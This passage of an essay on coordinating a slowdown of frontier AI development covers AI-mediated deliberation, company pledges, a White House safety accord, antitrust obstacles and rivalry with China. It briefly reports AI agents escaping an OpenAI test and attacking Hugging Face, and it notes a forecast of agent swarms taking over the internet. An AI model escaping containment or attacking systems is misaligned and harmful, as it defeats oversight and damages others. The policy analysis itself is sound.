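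The AI systems' advantage over the debaters seems to come from supplying more information faster. The AI systems wrote an average of 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. AI limited to human speed and length did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Similar limits on an AI mediator would be a simple safeguard, but they would slow it down, and it could still be as persuasive as a champion debater.

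The Habermas Machine offers less opportunity for manipulation because everyone sees and can criticise the same statement. A chatbot that coaches each participant privately, like the one in Revel's experiment, would be harder for the other participants to check. Tessler and colleagues found no sign that slanted statements from the Habermas Machine had caused the changes in opinion, but nobody had asked it to promote a position.

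Fake participants are another danger. In a commentary on California's programme, Carnegie Endowment (2026) warned that the case for AI-assisted consultation fails if organisers can't trust that the opinions come from real people. Drawing participants by lot from a verified list, as many citizens' assemblies do, protects against this much better than an open website, but fewer people are heard. Fake participants are less of a problem in talks between rival states, but each side would have to trust the mediator. The states could run separate models on the same proposals and treat large differences between the drafts as a warning.

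### Consultation without power

The more basic objection is that asking people what they want changes little if those in charge can ignore the answer. OpenAI, California and the European Commission all kept the final decision. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites Oleart and Palomo Hernández's argument that treating such technology as a solution can take the politics out of political questions. A company could also use a consultation to make its decisions look more democratic than they were.

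Even a willing government may struggle to use the results of deliberation. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, argues that democratic institutions lack the capacity to govern deliberation that uses AI. One modest remedy is to make officials account for what they did with the results. According to a California Legislature analysis, the bill AB 2103 proposed that the state report each year on what became of earlier recommendations.

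Public consultation can change policy when a body with authority acts on it. Tessler and colleagues' 2026 paper gives the example of American kidney transplants, where patients, doctors and others helped to replace the rule for allocating organs with one that weighs ten factors. That process took 20 years, which is far too slow for decisions about AI. In Ireland, a citizens' assembly considered abortion, the government then held a referendum in 2018, and voters changed the constitution.

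Public deliberation could be most useful where AI companies all prefer to race. They may do so in Fudenberg and Koh's model because other people bear much of the damage from a disaster. A representative assembly that heard the evidence and still wanted a slower pace could give a government the political support to impose one, though only on the developers it can regulate.

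## Whether anyone adopts the designs: competition law, domestic politics and rivalry between states

Even if the public supported a slower pace, a government would also have to want one, and it would need companies and perhaps rival states to cooperate. Whether people use a design is the last of the four tests of tractability, and events in the second half of 2026 provide evidence on it. Employees and heads of the leading American AI companies asked for a slower pace, and six companies promised the White House more safety checks. By early December Anthropic had postponed one training run, but the companies had not agreed on any limit to the speed of development.

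### From a staff statement to a White House accord

In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that AI might soon advance faster than people can understand or control it. They wrote that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division.

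The statement committed nobody to slowing down, but it helped create common knowledge, which means that everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. In a stag hunt, developers need that assurance before they hold back. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed partly to create common knowledge. But most of the signatories can't decide what their companies do.

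OpenAI had meanwhile slowed down on its own. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reports that in August the company described a two-week pause in part of its training and said its largest planned run was still on hold. The headline suggests that Meta, a rival, did not slow down.

On 12 September Amodei published the essay that proposed embedded evaluators, then coordination among companies in democracies, and then coordination between governments. He thought this was urgent because AI was increasingly speeding up its own development and because about 1,200 AI agents had escaped from a test at OpenAI in July. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, according to the law firm Holland & Knight.

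Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX develops AI, publicly agreed with Amodei the same day. Exame's *Podemos perder o controle para a IA se corrida superar segurança* (2026) reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also welcomed a deliberate pace, and that Altman said pacing didn't mean stopping. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta didn't endorse the proposal. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*, he argued that companies already have a strong incentive to correct their models' behavior, because consumers won't buy a dangerous product.

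After these replies, each company had less reason to assume that its main rivals would reject any slowdown. But a company that intends to race can also say it favors restraint, and nobody had said how fast development should go. The only specific commitments were the promises to admit outside evaluators.

The government responded with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six companies announced on 29 September. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general.) Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* names the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Musk's company and the chipmaker Nvidia. In the one-page accord, the companies promised four layers of protection: internal controls on their models, a team to check the controls, an external auditor or evaluator,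 and a board committee to oversee everything. Zuckerberg could sign without having endorsed a slowdown, because none of the layers limits how fast a company may develop AI.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. It had no dates until 3 December, when the companies agreed on some with the government's AI task force. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, it is to have set minimum standards for those controls. The companies promised only to "aim" to hold the first board review by then, and they set no date for finishing an audit.

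Deadlines make a broken promise easier to notice, since anyone can ask on 1 January whether a company has hired an auditor, but they reveal much less about the auditor's work. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the government neither appoints a common auditor nor prescribes a testing method. Each company can therefore choose a lenient auditor, and rivals can't tell whether two favorable reports mean the same thing.

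The Accord may still have some legal effect. On the day the companies agreed on the dates, the Department of Justice published guidance on how prosecutors will judge companies' use of AI. *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the guidance cites the Accord, and that prosecutors may give a company credit for a serious safety program even if the program failed to prevent misconduct. But the guidance creates no new obligations, so the credit helps only a company that prosecutors have some other reason to investigate.

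### Five principles and a six-week delay

On 30 November Amodei published the second essay, this time asking for legislation. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises its five principles, which would apply only to frontier companies. They would have to assess risks whenever they started training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and regulators could block training, internal use or release. Every frontier company would have embedded evaluators. After training a much more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next one, and an agency could extend the wait. Regulators could also stop companies from training or deploying models above certain capability levels unless safety had improved to match. Amodei did not propose specific levels.

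A waiting period has an advantage over other speed limits because it slows development more when AI contributes more. Suppose a company needs 120 days to build its next model with the help of its old model, and would work either 1.5 or 3 times as fast with the help of its new model. The table shows how long the next model takes if the company uses the old model until the waiting period ends.

| Wait before using the new model | Work goes 1.5 times as fast | Work goes 3 times as fast |
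|---|---|---|
| None | 80 days | 40 days |
| 14 days | 85 days | 49 days |
| 60 days | 100 days | 80 days |
| 90 days | 110 days | 100 days |

With a 90-day wait, tripling the speed of research saves the company 20 days instead of 80. An inspector would check who had used the new model and for what, which is easier than measuring the acceleration, something METR found hard to do even from inside Anthropic. But Amodei would exempt safety work, which can be hard to separate from other research. Teaching a model to follow instructions more reliably, for example, makes it both safer and more useful.

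Anthropic is already trying a 14-day wait, which adds only five to nine days in the example. It also moved the start of its next model's main training from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. According to Diario TI, Amodei said no particular incident prompted this and called the company's voluntary measures experiments rather than permanent commitments.

Tech Trenches' blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders never saw the original date and won't see the new one. Anthropic decides when its safety work is finished, and it kept releasing products in the meantime. Embedded METR staff might be able to confirm the dates, but rivals would have to trust them.

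The post also mentions that on 26 October Anthropic had told investors, in its stock-market listing documents, that it was postponing the training of a new model by more than a month. This is better evidence of the delay than an essay alone, because a false statement in those documents would expose the company to legal penalties. Securities law thus supplied a little of the enforcement that the Accord lacks, though it does not penalise a company for ending a slowdown.

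OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for shared safety thresholds and suggests basing them partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. A model that gives every correct next word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and a better model scores lower. OpenAI published its own progress on this measure even though rivals could learn from it.

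Companies could compare their figures only if they tested their models on the same text and counted words the same way. The score also measures how capable a model is, not how safe. If Armstrong and colleagues are right, a leader that learns a rival is close behind could become less careful unless the companies had also agreed to hold back.

### Whether competitors may agree to slow down

Such an agreement might be illegal in the United States. On 18 September, four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on behalf of subscribers nationwide. They argue that the chief executives' public statements of 12 September amounted to a pact to slow down, and that this gives subscribers less for their money (Los Angeles Times, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

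The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements among competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat agreements to do certain things, such as fix prices or limit output, as illegal whatever the reason for them. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Holland & Knight thinks a court could classify a pacing agreement as a limit on output, in which case hardly any safety argument would make it legal. A court would be much more comfortable with companies that invested jointly in safety research but set their timetables separately.

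Assurance contracts are vulnerable under competition law because a pledge to slow down if four rivals do the same is a written agreement, and plaintiffs could easily prove that it existed. A slowdown is legally safest when each company chooses it alone, but the companies say they can't do that.

Legal risk also raises the amount of trust that restraint requires. In the first stag hunt between two developers, each had to be more than 50 percent sure that the other would hold back. If each expects a legal cost of 0.5 when both keep an agreement, mutual restraint is worth 2.5 instead of 3, and each must be more than 67 percent sure. At a cost of 1 or more, restraint is not the better choice even if each is certain that the other will hold back.

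The subscribers' lawsuit may not be costly enough to have that effect. Successful antitrust plaintiffs in the United States can collect three times their losses. If a slowdown cut the value of 20 million $240-a-year subscriptions by a tenth, one year's damages would be $480 million, or $1.44 billion after tripling. Clubic reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares at valuations of around $1 trillion or more, so they could afford that amount. Criminal charges or a court order ending the agreement would worry them more.

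Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations, while Altman saw no need to wait for one. In October, Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey of antitrust experts by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, most respondents opposed an exemption but would welcome guidance from the authorities. One pointed out that industries have often used safety as a pretext for standards that reduced competition.

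Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that current and former officials take a similar view. The Justice Department's antitrust chief has offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern, and in 2014 the authorities reassured companies that they could share technical information about cyberattacks. Companies could probably exchange warnings about dangerous model behavior in the same way. But agreements on capability limits, release dates or the pace of development are much closer to what competition law forbids. Official guidance wouldn't stop private plaintiffs from suing, although courts might find it persuasive.

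Experts disagree about how far the law already protects a slowdown. Clubic quotes David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, as arguing that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and competition. A lawyer in Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* also sees more room for joint safety work than the argument about waivers suggests. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the companies made trouble for themselves by announcing a slowdown, when they could have presented shared safety procedures as the goal and delayed releases as a side effect.

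Even a safety standard can break competition law if companies agree not to exceed it. The European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion for agreeing not to clean exhaust fumes better than the law required. An AI agreement should therefore set a minimum level of safety and leave every company free to do more.

Legislation would avoid most of these problems. Companies that obey the same legal limit aren't conspiring, and American law generally protects rivals that lobby for a law together. A legislature could also bind companies that would never have signed an agreement. But passing a law means persuading politicians, some of whom don't want a slowdown.

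### A government that wants to win

In September, Trump rejected the call to slow down. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports that he doesn't share fears of AI escaping control and that he says nobody can hold back its development. The official aim of the task force that set the Accord's deadlines is to keep America in the lead.

Better inspections won't restrain a government that worries little about losing control of AI, because it would race even against a rival it trusted. It would hold back only if its beliefs, its voters' demands or the payoffs changed.

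The administration does not oppose every safety measure, however. It asked for auditors and internal controls, which slow companies only a little and might prevent an embarrassing accident. This fits the theory fairly well, since a government that sees AI as a contest would accept precautions that let it keep the lead. The Accord is therefore weak evidence that the administration would accept a real limit on speed.

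Supporters of pacing disagree about whether the United States should act before it has an international agreement. *How to pace the US frontier*, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, considers starting with domestic regulation, although an earlier plan by the group put international coordination first. Acting at home first would let regulators test their methods on companies they can inspect and punish, but critics could accuse them of handing the lead to China.

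### The charge that incumbents would protect themselves

Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal antitrust authorities, and doubts the companies' motives. According to Mondaq, he told an audience in Washington, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, accused Anthropic and OpenAI of using safety as a pretext for building a cartel.

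A slowdown could help companies that are already ahead. If nobody may train a model above a certain capability, a company that already sells one just below the limit keeps its customers, and newcomers can match it but not surpass it. Safety rules also tend to have fixed costs. A $20 million audit is trivial for a company with $20 billion in revenue but would ruin one with $20 million in revenue.

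Amodei's proposals reduce some of these advantages. Smaller companies would be exempt, states could pass stricter laws, and companies that followed the rules could still be sued. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees with keeping both state laws and liability. A company that wanted only legal protection would be unlikely to propose these terms. But a small company would lose its exemption just as it became a serious rival, so newcomers would still have reason to complain.

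The companies' motives matter less than whether a rule works. A slowdown can protect both the public and the incumbents, and governments can tax the incumbents' extra profits or require them to license their technology. Regulators could also apply each new safety requirement to models already on sale. A company proposing a rule would then have to pay to comply with it too, so its proposal would show that it wanted more than to keep competitors out.

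Mowshowitz makes a different criticism, which doesn't depend on bad faith. Anthropic tries to stay near the front so that its safety practices will influence other companies, a strategy Amodei calls a "race to the top". Amodei admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz thinks the influence doesn't justify the acceleration, because even Anthropic's precautions fall far short of what superintelligence would require. A company following this strategy has good reason to propose rules for everyone, but little reason to fall far behind while it waits for them.

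### China and the developers outside an agreement

Chinese reactions to the September proposal were hostile. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Xi Jinping dismissed it as a "Cold War playbook". The Global Times, a newspaper owned by China's Communist Party, described it as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and shut China out of global AI governance.

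That reaction is understandable from the country that is behind. Amodei would seek coordination with China while keeping the controls that stop American companies from selling it the best chips. China would stay in second place without getting the shared technology that, in Stafford and Trager's model, makes such a deal worthwhile for the laggard. American supporters could answer that chips sold now can't be taken back if the deal fails. Each side then sees the other's precaution as a reason not to trust it.

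The two governments have still made some progress. iDNES.cz reports that Trump and Xi discussed AI and agreed that safety measures were necessary. In the November essay, Amodei welcomed White House steps towards a hotline with China for reporting incidents. A hotline could keep one government from mistaking an escaped AI system for an attack. But each government would hear only what the other chose to report, so the hotline couldn't reveal a secret training run.

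If Chinese developers did not slow down too, American companies could slow down only for as long as their lead lasted. Suppose Chinese developers are nine months behind and keep moving at their usual speed. They catch up in nine months if the Americans stop completely, and in 18 months if the Americans go half as fast. Either way, the best AI in the world is then nine months behind where it would otherwise have been, so the delay equals the original lead.

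Amodei thinks an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. If the American lead is nine months, gaining that much time would also require slowing Chinese developers, either by agreement or by denying them chips. Tighter chip controls could lengthen the lead, but they also support the Chinese view that pacing is a way to keep China behind. If Chinese developers learn from American models, the lead will shrink faster than the example suggests.

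Other developers could also undermine an agreement. Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House meeting in September but didn't sign the Accord. A developer can also publish its model's weights, the numbers that determine what the model does, and nobody can recall them. Any frontier agreement would therefore have to expand or tighten as cheaper computing lets more developers reach the dangerous level. The largest companies are still the right place to start, because followers can't copy their methods until they have invented them.

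### What the participants took from theory

There is little public evidence that the people behind these events relied on formal game theory or scored forecasts. The clearest sign of game theory is Schulman's mention of common knowledge. Leo Gao of OpenAI, who also signed the July statement, wrote that nobody was willing to stop alone and that everyone had to coordinate. This fits a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma, but many people would reach the same conclusion without game theory. Executives and officials may have used models or forecasts in private.

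Amodei made a forecast in September, when he worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He gave no probability, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for it. The forecast is also about what a swarm could do rather than what one will do, so a year without such an attack wouldn't prove him wrong. Forecasters could have made it more useful by estimating, for instance, the chance that AI agents will compromise a million outside computers before September 2027.

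Influence seems to have run mostly from events to theory. Fudenberg and Koh cite the July statement and METR's work as examples. The Accord lacks the features that matter most in the theory, such as a penalty for breaches and a way for rivals to detect them quickly.

### Power, law and preparation

For a sceptic, the events of 2026 settle the matter. The leaders of the main American companies said publicly that they wanted a slower pace, and economists had already explained how conditional promises, inspections and penalties work. The companies still didn't agree to one, because the president wanted to win, anyone who signed an agreement risked legal action, and China saw a trap. Alberto concludes that technology is a form of power, but a weaker one than political power. On this view, another theorem about monitoring would have changed nothing, and a frightening accident caused the changes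 that did happen.

The sceptic is largely right about what blocked a slowdown in 2026. But accidents also create openings, and people in a hurry use whatever is ready. METR, for example, had piloted embedded evaluators inside AI companies early in the year, months before Amodei called for them, and its staff were working in Anthropic by October. By contrast, nobody had a tested way to measure a company's speed, and the Accord has no speed limit. The evaluators show that a design can move from a trial to daily use within a year when a company wants it. The comparison doesn't prove that preparation made the difference, since evaluators also burden a company much less than slowing down would.

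Nuclear testing is an older example. Scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva in 1958 to work out how to detect secret tests, and their governments then negotiated for years without agreeing on a ban. In October 1962 the Cuban missile crisis brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war. By the following August they had set up a hotline and signed a treaty with Britain that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests, mainly because they still couldn't agree on inspections.

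The crisis gave the leaders a reason to sign, which the scientists could not have given them. But the treaty covered only the tests that each side could detect from outside, and left out those that would have required inspectors on the other's territory. A crisis over AI could similarly lead governments to quickly accept whatever they already know how to check and leave out the rest. It could also make things worse if each government blamed the other for the accident.

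Preparation is comparatively easy. Governments and companies could agree on a common audit method, practise using the hotline, test ways of proving that a company hasn't used a new model during a waiting period, and draft a law that permits a coordinated slowdown in stated circumstances. None of this requires Trump or Xi to give up the race now. The companies could begin with the Accord, which commits them to meet regularly to develop standards and leaves open the possibility that those standards will become law.
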